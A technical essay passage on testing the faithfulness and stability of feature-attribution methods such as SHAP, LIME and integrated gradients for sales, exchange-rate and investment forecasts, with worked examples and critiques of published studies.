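For most owners, the simplest remedy is to move tied inputs as a group. Hooker and Mentch give a statistical reason. In a linear regression, an input's importance under conditional permutation is proportional to its squared coefficient multiplied by the variance that the other inputs can't predict. As two rates become more closely tied, that variance and the importance of each rate shrink toward zero. Retraining the model without one of them has the same weakness. Hooker and Mentch say the most reliable check they know of is to remove or permute pairs of inputs together and then retrain the model.

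A stress test can use the same idea without retraining. The owner chooses a shock to one rate, uses past data to estimate how far the other usually moves with it, and changes both. If the two-year rate has typically risen by 0.9 points for each 1-point rise in the one-year rate, a test that raises the one-year rate by 1 point also raises the two-year rate by 0.9. The test assumes the estimated relation would hold for a shock of that size, which is doubtful when the shock is larger than any in the data.

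In the two-lag example, f₁ and f₃ both forecast 0.4 when both lags are lowered to 0.8. That is the right answer for ordinary conditions, but it does not show how the models differ. The owner therefore also needs a separate scenario in which only one lag moves. This scenario needs to be labelled as a break in the relation, with a reason to think the break could happen. In it, f₃ forecasts 0.9.

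## Exchange-rate and sales forecasts: testing faithfulness by removing inputs

Running the two-lag model f₃ once more confirms that its forecast rises to 0.9 when only the older lag falls, but a single run can't confirm an attribution, because a score such as 1.5 for momentum is a share of credit, not a forecast. Researchers therefore usually test how the scores rank the inputs. They replace the inputs with neutral values, starting with the highest-ranked, and record how fast the forecast changes. If the ranking is faithful, the first few replacements should change the forecast a lot.

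### Deletion, insertion and the mask

Masking a value means replacing it with its neutral value. Let x⁽ᵏ⁾ be the input x with its k highest-ranked values masked. A deletion curve plots the size of the change in the forecast, |f(x) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)|, against k, and rises quickly if the ranking is good. An insertion curve starts from a fully masked input and tracks the distance from the original forecast as the real values are restored in order of rank. With a good ranking, this distance should shrink quickly.

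Ozyegen, Ilic and Cevik (2020), in *Evaluation of Local Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting*, adapted two summary measures from classification to forecasting. The area over the perturbation curve for regression (AOPCR) is the average change over the first K removals:

AOPCR = (1/K) Σₖ ( f(x) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾) )

Higher is better. The ablation percentage threshold (APT) is the smallest share of the n inputs that the analyst has to remove before the forecast moves by a set percentage α:

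APT = smallest k/n for which |f(x⁽ᵏ⁾) − f(x)| ≥ α·|f(x)|

A lower value is better. Because the changes in AOPCR can be positive or negative, Ozyegen and colleagues calculate both measures twice, once for the inputs that raise the forecast most and once for those that lower it most.

In the two-input model with m = 2 and s = 0.5, the forecast is 2. The table shows how far the forecast falls after removing one input and after removing both, for two masks.

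| Order of removal | Mask (0, 0): one, two | Average | Mask (1, 0): one, two | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum first | 2, 2 | 2 | 0.5, 1 | 0.75 |
| Sentiment first | 1, 2 | 1.5 | 1, 1 | 1 |

The better ranking puts momentum first under the zero mask and sentiment first under the mask (1, 0). Gradient saliency ranks sentiment first, so it gives the better ranking only under the mask (1, 0). Integrated gradients ranks momentum first from a baseline of zero and sentiment first from a baseline of (1, 0), so it gives the better ranking only when the mask matches its baseline. An analyst who picks the mask can therefore decide which method looks more faithful, without changing the model or the data. Masked inputs can also be off-manifold, in which case part of the change in the forecast comes from giving the model unfamiliar data.

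### Store sales: the winner depends on the measure

Ozyegen and colleagues tested SHAP and ablation on forecasts of electricity use and of daily sales at Rossmann drugstores. Each sales forecast used ten features over 30 days, or 300 inputs, and covered the next twelve days. The models were an LSTM, gradient-boosted trees and a small feedforward network. Ablation scored each input by replacing it alone with its average. The faithfulness tests used K = 10 and α = 10 percent, and replaced removed inputs with random draws from the same feature's values.

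The table gives the sales results for inputs that raise the forecast, with sales on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Ranking | AOPCR | APT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | SHAP | 0.095 | 11.7 |
| LSTM | Ablation | 0.085 | 9.3 |
| LSTM | Random | 0.000 | 36.2 |
| Boosted trees | SHAP | 0.079 | 15.0 |
| Boosted trees | Ablation | 0.066 | 23.2 |
| Boosted trees | Random | −0.001 | 61.1 |
| Feedforward | SHAP | 0.037 | 63.1 |
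| Feedforward | Ablation | 0.003 | 81.0 |
| Feedforward | Random | 0.000 | 84.2 |

For the LSTM, SHAP scores best on AOPCR and ablation scores best on APT. The measures cover different parts of the ranking, since AOPCR depends only on the top ten inputs, while an APT of 9.3 percent corresponds to 28 of the 300 inputs. APT is also sensitive to forecasts that never move by 10 percent, which Ozyegen and colleagues count as 100 percent. If removing three inputs were enough in nine cases out of ten and the tenth forecast never moved that far, the average APT would be 10.9 percent, with 10 points coming from the one failure. The difference between 9.3 and 11.7 percent could therefore come from a few unusual forecasts.

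SHAP can predict the effects of ablation better than one-at-a-time ablation does, for example when inputs overlap. Suppose again that momentum is the sum of two half-month returns of 1 each. Setting either half to zero lowers the forecast by 0.5, and setting sentiment to zero lowers it by 1, so ablation ranks sentiment first. The Shapley values are 0.75 for each half and 0.5 for sentiment, so they rank the halves first. Removing the inputs cumulatively in the ablation order lowers the forecast by a total of 1, 1 and 2 after successive removals, an average of 1.33. In the Shapley order, the totals are 0.5, 2 and 2, an average of 1.5. One-at-a-time ablation misses the joint effect of the two halves, while Shapley values include it because they also cover cases in which one half is already missing.

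The mask may also have helped SHAP. It used random draws from past values, which resemble the background sample that SHAP software normally uses, whereas the ablation scores were based on averages. Separating this possible advantage from the effect of overlap would require a test that used averages as the mask.

### Exchange rates and the missing control

In *NVExplain*, Li, Ravikiran and Gautam (2026) ran removal tests on exchange-rate forecasts from MOMENT, a network already trained on many kinds of time series. The network used the latest 512 values to forecast the next 72, and the explanations ranked the latest 128 lags. The tests replaced each removed value with its series' average over the whole data set.

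Their main measure is a pass rate. A forecast horizon passes if masking the top-ranked lags changes the forecast by at least a set percentage and clearly more than masking random or bottom-ranked lags. They also report the area over the curve, and the difference between that area and the area obtained by removing the lowest-ranked lags first.

| Ranking | Pass rate (%) | Area over the curve | Gap | Time (seconds) |
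|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 17.3 | 0.056 | 0.001 | 0.0 |
| Attention | 13.3 | 0.122 | −0.090 | 0.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 83.8 | 0.173 | 0.134 | 53.9 |
| TimeSHAP | 67.6 | 0.246 | 0.222 | 31.2 |
| NVExplain, flow only | 88.9 | 0.279 | 0.255 | 5.6 |
| NVExplain, full | 59.9 | 0.183 | 0.150 | 9.2 |

Integrated gradients has a higher pass rate than TimeSHAP but a smaller area over the curve. The pass rate is the share of horizons at which the effect exceeds a threshold, by any amount, while the area measures the average size of the effect. A ranking with moderate effects at nearly every horizon would therefore have a higher pass rate than one with large effects at two thirds of them, even though the second could have a larger area. The result for the one-day horizon is more useful than either average to an owner who trades only on that forecast.

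Attention weights, which set how heavily a network draws on each part of its input, have a lower pass rate than a random ranking. But their area over the curve is more than twice as large, so their top-ranked lags influence the forecasts more than a random selection does. The pass rate is low because attention ranked the lags badly, which made the gap negative. Masking the lags with the least attention changed the forecasts by 0.212 on average, compared with 0.122 for those with the most.

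NVExplain's own flow ranking does best on every measure except speed. It works as follows:

1. Move a window forward through the data one step at a time, and record the network's internal representation of each window.
2. Measure the distance m between each representation and the next.
3. Add up these distances, giving less weight to older ones.

In symbols, the score of lag j for horizon h is

S(j, h) = Σₐ m_{t−1−a} · exp(−a/s_h), for a from 0 to j − 1

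where t is the date of the forecast, a is the age of a step and s_h sets how slowly the weights decay. A final calculation turns the scores for each horizon into shares that add up to 1, without changing their order.

The decay over time therefore comes from the formula, not from anything Li and colleagues measured in the network. Every term in the printed formula is zero or positive, so the total never falls as j increases, and the lags rank in the same order for any network and any data. The removal tests use only that order. If j counts back from the present, the oldest lag would rank first, but the published chart for weather data shows importance concentrated on recent lags. Either the index runs the other way or the program differs from the printed formula.

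If the program instead scored each lag by its own term in the sum, the order could depend on the network, but recent lags would still have a large advantage. With s_h = 20, a step 40 days ago would need to be 7.4 times as large as the latest step to get the same score.

The obvious control is to rank the lags from most to least recent, which requires no access to the model and no computing time. Li and colleagues did not include it, and their random ranking is a weak substitute because a random choice of ten lags out of 128 contains the latest value only about 8 percent of the time. Recency should also do very well on exchange rates, because repeating the latest rate is a hard forecast to beat. The results are good evidence that MOMENT relies on recent exchange rates, but not that the distances between its internal representations add any information beyond recency.

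A weight-randomisation check, which Adebayo and colleagues proposed in 2018 for image classifiers, would help settle the matter. The analyst replaces the trained weights with random numbers and recomputes the explanation. If the explanation hardly changes, it can't depend on what the model learned. A ranking from the printed flow formula would fail because its order would not change. Sarpong and Commey call such checks necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass and still be uninformative.

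### Grocery sales and the hidden promotion effect

*How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (Kechyn, 2026) studies a convolutional network trained on 174,685 series of grocery sales, one for each product in each shop. The network forecasts 16 days of sales from the previous 90 days of sales and promotions, which make up 180 inputs. Kechyn ran deletion and insertion tests on 30 randomly chosen series and compared each curve with one produced by deleting or inserting the inputs in random order.

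The average gap between the curves was statistically significant for both deletion (0.217, p < 0.001) and insertion (0.271, p < 0.01). But the gaps varied widely between series, with standard deviations of 0.24 and 0.44. If they followed a normal distribution, the ranking would do worse than random for about 18 percent of series on deletion and 27 percent on insertion. Kechyn rightly limits the claim to the average series, but an average is little reassurance to a shop manager deciding how much of one product to order.

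Repeating the tests with five random seeds gave similar gaps, from 0.216 to 0.263 for deletion and from 0.269 to 0.284 for insertion. However, the seeds changed only the background sample for SHAP, so the repeats give little indication of how the results would vary with another 30 series. As with the exchange rates, the only comparison was with random order, which a ranking by recency might also have beaten.

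The background sample also makes it unclear which of the paper's two explanations Kechyn tested. One is a gradient-based version of SHAP that scores each input separately. The other, which Kechyn presents as the paper's contribution, splits the inputs into groups such as seasonal pattern, recent trend and promotion. It starts from a fully masked input, restores one group at a time and records how much the forecast changes at each step. Kechyn calls these changes counterfactual contributions.

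The ranking under test almost certainly came from SHAP, although the caption to the results describes them as a test of the counterfactual contributions. The tests rank individual inputs, which only the SHAP scores make possible, and the counterfactual method has no background sample for a seed to change. The published gaps therefore support SHAP, the method the paper set out to improve on, and don't test the counterfactual method.

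Kechyn's reason for introducing the new method still holds. Adding up the SHAP scores for a group of inputs can hide the group's effect, because positive and negative scores cancel. For a product that was almost always on promotion, the promotion scores could add up to nearly zero, which wrongly suggested that the network ignored promotions. Momentum scores zero in the two-input model at m = 4 and s = −0.5 for the same reason. It gets +1 from the capped term and −1 from its half of the product, yet setting it to zero would raise the forecast by 1.

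The counterfactual contributions avoid this cancellation by restoring the whole group at once. They also add up exactly to the forecast minus the masked forecast. Each is a difference between two forecasts that the owner can rerun, so a removal test is hardly necessary to confirm it. However, the contributions depend on the order of restoration. In the two-input model at m = 2 and s = 0.5, momentum's contribution is 1 if it is restored first and 2 if it is restored last, as in the Shapley calculation. The total is exact in either order, so it can't be used to choose between them. Kechyn acknowledges this and fixes a single order instead of averaging.

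If promotion comes last, its contribution is the ablation effect of switching promotions off. A shop manager probably wants to know this effect, and reporting it as an ablation effect would be clearer.

Kechyn also used the SHAP scores to measure how heavily the network relies on promotions, dividing each series' average absolute score on promotion days by its average on other days. Across 40 series, the median ratio was 1.02, and only about 20 percent had a ratio above 2. Kechyn concludes that promotions contribute little to most forecasts.

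The ratio alone can't support that conclusion. Suppose a model adds a fixed amount c to the forecast for each promotion day, and a share p of the days in the background sample have promotions. SHAP then gives the promotion input a score of (1 − p)c on a promotion day and −pc on any other day. The ratio of their sizes is (1 − p)/p, so if half the days have promotions, the ratio is 1 however large c is. Adding promotions to the model reduced its forecast error by only 0.6 percent, which does suggest a small effect. Switching the promotions off and rerunning the 40 forecasts would have measured the model's reliance on them directly.

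### Whether removal tests favour removal methods

All these tests evaluate an explanation by perturbing the inputs, so they may favour explanations that also come from perturbation. This bias is certain when there are two inputs and the deletion test uses the same mask as one-at-a-time ablation. Ablation then always wins, because it ranks the input with the larger effect first and the forecast after both removals is the same in either order.

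Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2019, lets the tester choose the perturbations more freely. It is the average squared error when the attribution is used as a forecast of the change:

infidelity = average over I of ( Σᵢ φᵢIᵢ − [ f(x) − f(x − I) ] )²

where I is the amount subtracted from the inputs and φᵢ is the attribution per unit of input i. Lower is better. For the forecast of 2 percent, integrated gradients from zero gives 1.5/2 = 0.75 per unit of momentum and 0.5/0.5 = 1 per unit of sentiment. The slopes are 0.5 and 2.

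If the perturbation I is very small, the slopes have almost no error and integrated gradients is wrong about both inputs. If I instead sets one input to zero, with each input equally likely to be chosen, the slopes have an infidelity of 0.5 and integrated gradients has 0.25. The ablation effects, 1 and 2 per unit, have an infidelity of zero because they are the changes that the test measures.

In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) examined a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for telling people why a model refused them credit. The procedure names a fixed number of factors, choosing those with the largest Shapley values. One removal test of this choice replaces many subsets of factors and correlates the fall in the model's score with the share of the named factors in each subset. Shanklin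 and colleagues prove that choosing by Shapley value gets the best possible result on this test if the subsets have the right weights.

A good result on a removal test may therefore show only that the method and the test use the same definition of importance. The choice of mask can favour a method in the same way. *xECGArch*, a study of networks that classify heart recordings, compared attribution methods on a network for short-term patterns. When the mask interpolated between neighbouring values, deep Taylor decomposition came first with a score of 0.546. When the mask was zero, it scored 0.209, below the 0.252 for a random ranking, and gradient times input came first with 0.529. Gradient times input estimates the effect of setting each input to zero, so it is unsurprising that it did well with that mask.

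The bias does not decide every result, since SHAP beat ablation on most of the sales tests. Baer, Grau and colleagues ran experiments on artificial series in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025). They found that one-at-a-time removal did not consistently beat integrated gradients on removal tests, even with a mask of zero. Schlegel and Keim defend such tests as an effective way to compare attributions in *A Deep Dive into Perturbations as Evaluation Technique for Time Series XAI* (2023). They used 16 masks because they expected one to be insufficient. These two papers are about classification.

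Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement until someone states what the explanation is meant to show about the model. Scores might be meant to predict the effect of small changes, to identify inputs that the forecast depends on, or to identify inputs that are enough to reproduce it. These purposes need different tests, and failing one test doesn't count against an explanation meant only for another purpose. This seems right, and it gives a model's owner a practical way to choose a mask. If the explanation is meant to show what happens when a news feed fails, the mask should be the value that the software inserts when the feed is down.

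In a classification test, a fall in the predicted class's score counts in favour of the explanation. Shanklin and colleagues point out that for other outputs, someone has to specify which changes count. For example, masking the top-ranked input might raise a return forecast from 2 to 3 percent. If only falls count, this result would count against the ranking, even though the input clearly affects the forecast.

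### Effects that cancel during the test

Ignoring the direction of each change solves only part of this problem, because the effects of removing different inputs can also cancel out. With m = 2 and s = −0.5, the two-input forecast is 0. Masking sentiment with zero raises it to 1, and then masking momentum returns it to 0, so a test that masked both at once would find no effect.

*TIMING* shows this in a model that predicts whether hospital patients will die. The test masked the top 10 percent of inputs together, using two rankings based on the same integrated-gradients scores. When the ranking used only the absolute size of the scores, 97.4 percent of the predictions stayed the same. The second ranking looks much better because only 85.5 percent stayed the same when it also used the signs, so that the top inputs all pushed the prediction the same way.

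The proposed remedy is to add up the size of every step:

cumulative difference = Σₖ |f(x⁽ᵏ⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾)|, for k from 0 to K − 1

For a classifier, the sum also runs over the classes. On this measure, the ranking by absolute size scored 0.342 and the signed ranking scored 0.248, which reverses their order. In the two-input example, removing sentiment first now scores 1 + 1 = 2, and removing momentum first scores 0.

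A ranking can inflate the cumulative measure by alternating between inputs with positive and negative effects, which makes the forecast swing back and forth. *TIMING* warns against exploiting this. The measure can also fail to separate good rankings from bad ones. With a zero mask, the forecast of 2 percent falls to zero without ever rising, so the steps add up to 2 in either order. To tell the rankings apart, the test has to stop before it has removed every input.

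A method's rank can change greatly with the measure used. On the hospital data, ContraLSP ranked second of 14 methods when the test removed the top fifth of inputs together and recorded the fall in the predicted probability, but last on the cumulative measure after 50 removals. Sarpong and Commey, who list several non-equivalent definitions of faithfulness, recommend using varied tests and reporting where the results conflict.

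### Retraining and planted effects

Remove and retrain (ROAR) is meant to deal with off-manifold inputs by training a new model on masked data, so that masked inputs resemble its training data. The analyst masks the top-ranked inputs throughout the data, retrains, and compares the drop in accuracy with the drop from masking the same number of random inputs. A companion test keeps only the top-ranked inputs and checks how well a new model can learn from them.

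As with the portfolio inputs, however, a retrained model may get the same information from another input, so ROAR's results describe the data more than the fitted model. If two lags are always equal and the original model uses only one, masking that lag does not reduce the retrained model's accuracy, and ROAR rates it as unimportant.

Retraining also takes a lot of computation. Testing ten methods at five levels of removal, with three training runs each, takes 150 runs. Forecasts of share returns also have little accuracy to lose. Gu and colleagues' best network had an out-of-sample R² of 0.4 percent, so chance differences between training runs could easily hide the loss of a useful input.

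Planting an effect in the data lets the analyst check attributions against a known answer. Baer and colleagues added patterns such as pulses, waves and trends to random noise, and trained networks to tell two classes apart by the height or length of the pattern. They then compared a removal test with a direct check of whether the attributions pointed to the planted pattern.

The two tests often disagreed. The attributions scored better against the known locations for the class with the taller or longer pattern in seven of eight data sets, but they scored better on the removal test for the other class in six of eight. The correlation between the two scores within each data set and class ranged only from −0.18 to 0.291.

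The removal test was not necessarily wrong, because Baer and colleagues know where they put the pattern but not which part of it the networks used. A network might recognise a sudden change of level using only the points where the level changes. An attribution that picked out those points would be faithful to the network but still score badly against the full pattern. The location of a planted pattern therefore shows what an attribution should pick out only if the model learned to use the whole pattern.

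*Faithful and Interpretable Explanations for Complex Ensemble Time Series Forecasts* (Zhao and Ma, 2025) adds an artificial price effect to real daily sales of Walmart departments from the M5 forecasting competition. In the paper's illustration, raising a product's price from $10 to $11 lowers demand by 10 units. The SHAP values for price had a correlation of 0.961 with the added effects.

This is a strong result for the model Zhao and Ma tested, but the forecasts came from AutoGluon, a program that combines many models. Permutation importance gave unstable results on that combination, so they trained boosted trees to imitate it and explained the trees instead. For the planted-effect test, they retrained the trees on the altered data. The correlation shows that SHAP can recover a price effect from boosted trees that have learned it, but not whether AutoGluon would use the price in the same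 way. The explanations of Chronos by Widener and colleagues had the same problem.

Correlation also doesn't measure differences in scale. If every SHAP value were half the true effect, the correlation would still be perfect, but a manager who used the values to set prices would expect half the real change in demand. Zhao and Ma report that the scales differed in their test and attribute this to how they constructed the planted effect. A comparison in units of sales would have been more useful.

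They planted only a separate effect of price, and caution that the result may not extend to interactions. Interactions are harder to test because even a known formula doesn't determine a correct score. In the two-input model, the product m·s contributes 1 to the forecast of 2 percent, but the formula doesn't determine how much of that 1 to attribute to momentum. A test can still compare an explanation with the forecasts at altered inputs, which the formula does determine.

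## An investment strategy's features: whether the ranking repeats

A ranking that does well on a removal test may still change when the owner reruns the method. Man and Chan (2020), in *The best way to select features?*, tested for this problem in permutation importance, LIME and SHAP, all of which normally involve random draws. They used random forests, and their data included the record of an investment strategy at their own firm, QTS Capital Management.

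### How far the ranks move

For each data set, Man and Chan trained a forest and ran every method on it 100 times with different random draws. In each run they ranked the features, with 1 for the most important, and then calculated the variance Vⱼ of each feature's rank over the 100 runs. Their instability index for the top k features is

I = √( (V₁ + V₂ + … + V_k) / k )

The index is measured in places in the ranking, and zero means the order never changed. If momentum and sentiment each came first in half of the runs and second in the other half, both variances would be 0.25 and the index would be 0.5. A completely random order of n features gives an index of about √((n² − 1)/12), which is 3.7 places for 13 features and 44 for 153. The index is therefore suitable for comparing methods on the same data, but not for comparing data sets with different numbers of features.

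Permutation importance was the least stable method on two artificial data sets and two public ones (breast-cancer diagnoses and Boston house prices). LIME was more stable than SHAP for the top-ranked features on two of these four data sets, but SHAP was more stable on the artificial data when the list included most of the features. On the trading data, LIME had the lowest index for lists of 5 to 152 features. Man and Chan conclude that LIME is the best of the three for human interpretation.

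That conclusion depends on the program they used for SHAP. Another program, TreeExplainer, calculates the values directly from the trees without random draws, so its index on a fixed forest is exactly zero. Man and Chan acknowledge this, but they chose a program that samples because they wanted results relevant to other kinds of model, and because a forest would change between refits. But sampling new orders of the features doesn't reproduce the differences between two forests. On one fixed forest, SHAP can be the most repeatable of the three methods.

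Later studies also conflict with the result for LIME. Xiao and Fu (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of Post-Hoc Feature Attribution Methods on Tabular Financial Data*, found that LIME varied most across repeated runs. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) found SHAP more stable than LIME on data unrelated to markets.

A method can consistently rank a feature first even if that feature did not directly determine the outcome. One artificial data set had 40 features: ten that determined the outcome, ten redundant combinations of those ten, and twenty of noise. LIME ranked the same redundant feature first in all 100 runs. SHAP ranked another redundant feature first in about 80 runs, and permutation importance most often ranked one of the ten real drivers first, but less consistently. LIME and SHAP were not necessarily wrong about the model, because each redundant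 feature carries information from several drivers and the forest may well have relied on them.

### More draws and better forecasts

Man and Chan also increased the number of draws averaged within each run from 1 to 1,000. The index fell steadily but levelled off above zero on three of the four data sets. They conclude that the methods don't converge on a single set of features.

The evidence for that is weak, because near-ties take a very large number of shuffles to resolve. Suppose one shuffle measures a feature's importance with a random error of 0.01, and the true importances of two features differ by 0.0001. After 1,000 shuffles of each, the owner would still get their order wrong about 41 percent of the time. Reducing this to 1 percent would take about 109,000 shuffles of each. The twenty noise features probably produced many such near-ties. The variation persisted when Man and Chan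 removed the redundant features, which fits this explanation.

To see whether the choice of method affected forecasts, the researchers trained a new forest on only the features with above-average importance. The table gives results on test data. For the trading data, the AUC measures how well the forest ranks profitable trades above losing ones.

| Features kept by | Artificial data: AUC | Trading data: AUC | Trading data: accuracy (%) |
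|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | 0.899 | 0.623 | 60.0 |
| LIME | 0.856 | 0.625 | 60.9 |
| SHAP | 0.856 | 0.630 | 62.8 |
| No selection | 0.841 | 0.582 | 53.8 |

LIME and SHAP had identical results on every measure for this artificial data set, almost certainly because they kept the same features, although they ranked different ones first. On the trading data, the choice of method made no meaningful difference. If the strategy's 464 trades were spread evenly over time, about 125 of them fell in the test period, which gives each accuracy a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Even the gain over using all 153 features is uncertain.

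The forest predicted whether each trade would make money, so that the strategy could skip the likely losers. This raised the Sharpe ratio from 0.36 to 0.74 with all the features, and to 0.83 with the 24 that LIME selected. Most of the improvement therefore came from using the forest rather than from selecting features. Man and Chan averaged the two higher figures over 100 forests with different seeds. This averages out the effect of the seed, but the results could still owe something to chance because the test period was only 22 months.

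### Four kinds of stability

Man and Chan measured only the variation that comes from random draws inside the explanation method. A ranking can also change for other reasons, which need different measures.

| What changes | What stays fixed | Common measures |
|---|---|---|
| The input, slightly | Model and method | Local Lipschitz estimate, maximum sensitivity, relative stability |
| The method's random seed or background sample | Model and input | Instability index, overlap of the top features |
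| The data, as time passes, with or without a refit | Type of model and method | Rank correlation between periods, distance between importance shares |
| The fitted model, among equally accurate ones | Task and method | Kendall's W, flip rate |

Hadji Misheva and Osterrieder complained in 2023 that nobody had tested stability measures on financial data. They were referring to measures such as the Lipschitz estimate and relative stability; Man and Chan had already applied their rank-based index to trades. Researchers have since published many more results for lending and fraud detection, but few for forecasting. *A Benchmark Study on the Stability of Interpretability in Credit Scoring* (2025) describes the subject as underexplored and lacking standard methods even in credit scoring.

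### Small changes in the input

The local Lipschitz estimate is the largest value, over inputs x′ close to x, of

‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

where φ is the list of attribution scores and ‖·‖ is the length of a list of numbers treated as an arrow. Maximum sensitivity omits the division and reports the largest change in the scores within a set distance r. Relative stability divides the percentage change in the scores by the percentage change in the input, the forecast or the model's internal representation.

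When momentum in the two-input model passes its cap, moving from 0.99 to 1.01 with s = 0.5, its slope drops by 1 over a distance of 0.02, so the Lipschitz ratio for gradient saliency is about 50. Integrated gradients attributions from a zero baseline rise from 1.2375 to 1.2525 for momentum and from 0.2475 to 0.2525 for sentiment, a ratio of about 0.8. A step across the cap one hundredth as long would raise the saliency ratio to about 5,000, so the Lipschitz estimate for saliency has no upper limit here. Maximum sensitivity is easier to interpret. It is about 1 for saliency and 0.03 for integrated gradients if only momentum moves, by at most 0.02 from 0.99.

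The jump in the slope comes from the model, so it doesn't count against saliency as an explanation. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) notes a similar criticism, that such measures can unfairly penalise changes in attributions. A common remedy is SmoothGrad, which averages slopes over noisy copies of the input. With noise spread evenly over ±0.1 in momentum, the average slope moves only from 1.05 to 0.95, and the ratio falls to about 5. But the model never has a slope of 1.05 or 0.95 at this level of sentiment. The smoothed slope describes the effect of a typical small move around the cap, which may be what an owner wants, provided the report gives the size of the noise.

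Maximum sensitivity is also lower when the scores are small, so dividing every score by 1,000 makes an explanation look a thousand times more stable. *FRInGe* (2026) avoids this by first rescaling each set of scores to the same length, but an explanation that gives the same scores for every input would still get zero, the best possible result.

Something close to this happened in *Time to Focus*, a 2022 benchmark by Mercier, Bhatt and colleagues. It compared twelve attribution methods on six non-financial time-series data sets, using a convolutional network that classified each series. Dynamask had a sensitivity of exactly zero on every data set because it pushes each score to either 0 or 1. It was among the worst methods at finding the points the network needed for its prediction.

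Mercier and colleagues concluded that gradient methods did better on infidelity, and perturbation methods on sensitivity and continuity. The gradient methods' advantage on infidelity was slight, and occlusion, a perturbation method, had the best score on one data set. Continuity is the average difference between the scores of neighbouring time steps, so it measures smoothness within one explanation, not stability between two explanations. Dynamask and occlusion smooth their scores by design. Plain ablation does not, and its continuity averaged 0.063 across the six data sets, almost the same as the 0.064 for integrated gradients.

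The sensitivity results, which come from a single series in each data set, don't separate an explanation's response to a changed input from its random variation between runs. GradientShap is similar to integrated gradients but uses random samples, and on one data set its sensitivity was 0.94, compared with 0.12 for integrated gradients. LIME and KernelSHAP, which also sample, scored badly too. Much of the sensitivity measured for these three methods may be random variation that would appear even if the input stayed the same. An owner can check this by recomputing the explanation on the same input with a new seed.

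The same caution applies to *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025), which uses bank and home-equity lending data. On a neural network, LIME and SHAP were much less robust than DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activity with its activity at a baseline and needs no random sampling.

Schlegel and Keim (2023), in *Introducing the Attribution Stability Indicator*, proposed a measure that doesn't reward explanations for never changing. Like a deletion test, it masks the points that an attribution ranks highest in a time series, but it then computes the attribution again. The score, where lower is better, is

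ASI = ¼ [ w₁b + w₂(1 − J) + w₃A + w₄(1 − T) ]

Here b is 0 if the predicted class changes and 1 if it doesn't, and J is the distance between the old and new class probabilities. A is the correlation between the old and new attributions, and T is the correlation between the old and new series, both rescaled from 0 to 1. The user chooses the weights w. A method does well if slightly altering its top-ranked points changes both the class and the attribution.

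Despite its name, the indicator rewards instability. It does so even when the class stays the same, because its parts are added together. An attribution that changed at random would score higher on A. Schlegel and Keim write that they wanted to emphasise the attributions and the series, but their weights of 0.5, 1, 0.5 and 3 give the attributions one of the smallest shares. They tested the indicator on engine noise and household electrical devices. To use it on return forecasts, an owner would have to define classes, such as trade and no trade.

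### Inputs nudged to change the explanation

Someone who controls the inputs can exploit unstable explanations. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (2026) treats this as a search problem. The attacker keeps every value within a small distance ε of the original, requires the classifier to predict a target class, and moves the explanation as close as possible to a target explanation. If the target class is the original class, only the explanation changes.

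The same trick works on the two-input model. Starting from m = 0.99 and s = 0.5, raising momentum to 1.01 and lowering sentiment to 0.4802 leaves the forecast at 1.485. Momentum's slope falls from 1.5 to 0.48, while both integrated-gradients scores change by at most 0.005. If the owner reported slopes, a data vendor could therefore make a feature look less influential without changing any trades.

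*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) bounds the change in an explanation by the product of two sensitivities, the output's sensitivity to the input and the explanation's sensitivity to the output. The example also shows that this theoretical guarantee fails for slopes, which changed a great deal while the output did not change at all.

### Seeds and background samples

SHAP's ranking can change when the software draws a new background sample, even if the model and the input stay the same. For example, an owner might draw the background at random so that each row is equally likely to be (0, 0) or (1, 0), the two baselines used earlier for the forecast of 2 percent. If a share p of the sample is (1, 0), momentum gets 1.5 − 1.25p and sentiment gets 0.5 + 0.25p, so momentum ranks first when p is below two thirds. Sentiment ranks first in about 17 percent of samples with ten background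 rows, and in less than one in a thousand with 100 rows.

Real models have more features and closer scores, so 100 rows may not be enough. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026), Hwang, Lee and colleagues explained the same predictions five times, using a different sample of 100 rows each time. On Give Me Some Credit, a set of 45,000 borrowers, two runs on the same neural network gave different top features for the same borrower in 42.9 percent of comparisons. On the much smaller German Credit data, the top feature stayed the same in about 96 percent of runs. These results are from credit scoring, and some of the variation may come from SHAP's other random draws, which Hwang and colleagues could not fully control.

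Whether they saw a problem depended on the measure. When they measured the overall size of the change in scores, almost no comparison exceeded the threshold they had set from randomly generated scores. When they measured how much the set of top three features changed, up to 49 percent of comparisons exceeded the corresponding threshold. This second measure is one minus the share of all listed features that appear in both lists, so replacing one of three features gives 0.5. Small changes in the scores can reorder features that are nearly tied, and a customer who receives a list of reasons sees only the order.

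Replacing the random background with a few cluster averages made the results much more consistent between runs. But on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the top three features then differed substantially from those computed with the full training data in 78 to 90 percent of comparisons. For a decision tree, the figure was 89 percent with cluster averages and only 6 percent with random samples.

Global rankings also depend on which cases the owner explains. Kendall's W, a common measure for this, runs from 0 for no agreement among several rankings to 1 for perfect agreement. It is closely related to Man and Chan's index. When both cover all n features and there are no ties,

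I = √( (1 − W)(n² − 1)/12 )

so √(1 − W) is the index as a fraction of its value for random orders. In *Shapley Value-Guided Adaptive Ensemble Learning for Explainable Financial Fraud Detection* (2026), W across 30 subsamples of 200 cases was 0.99 for XGBoost but only 0.50 for an LSTM. By this formula, the ranks moved about 9 percent as far as random ones for XGBoost and 71 percent as far for the LSTM. The study used a different SHAP program for each model, so the gap may not be entirely due to the models.

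### New data and refits

When a ranking changes from one year to the next, the cause may be the data or the refitted model. *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection* (2026) sensibly separates the two by explaining both a fixed model and a model retrained monthly, every month. Changes in the fixed model's explanations can come only from the transactions, and any additional variation in the retrained model's explanations comes from retraining. The study measures the distance between consecutive months' importance shares and each month's rank correlation with the first month.

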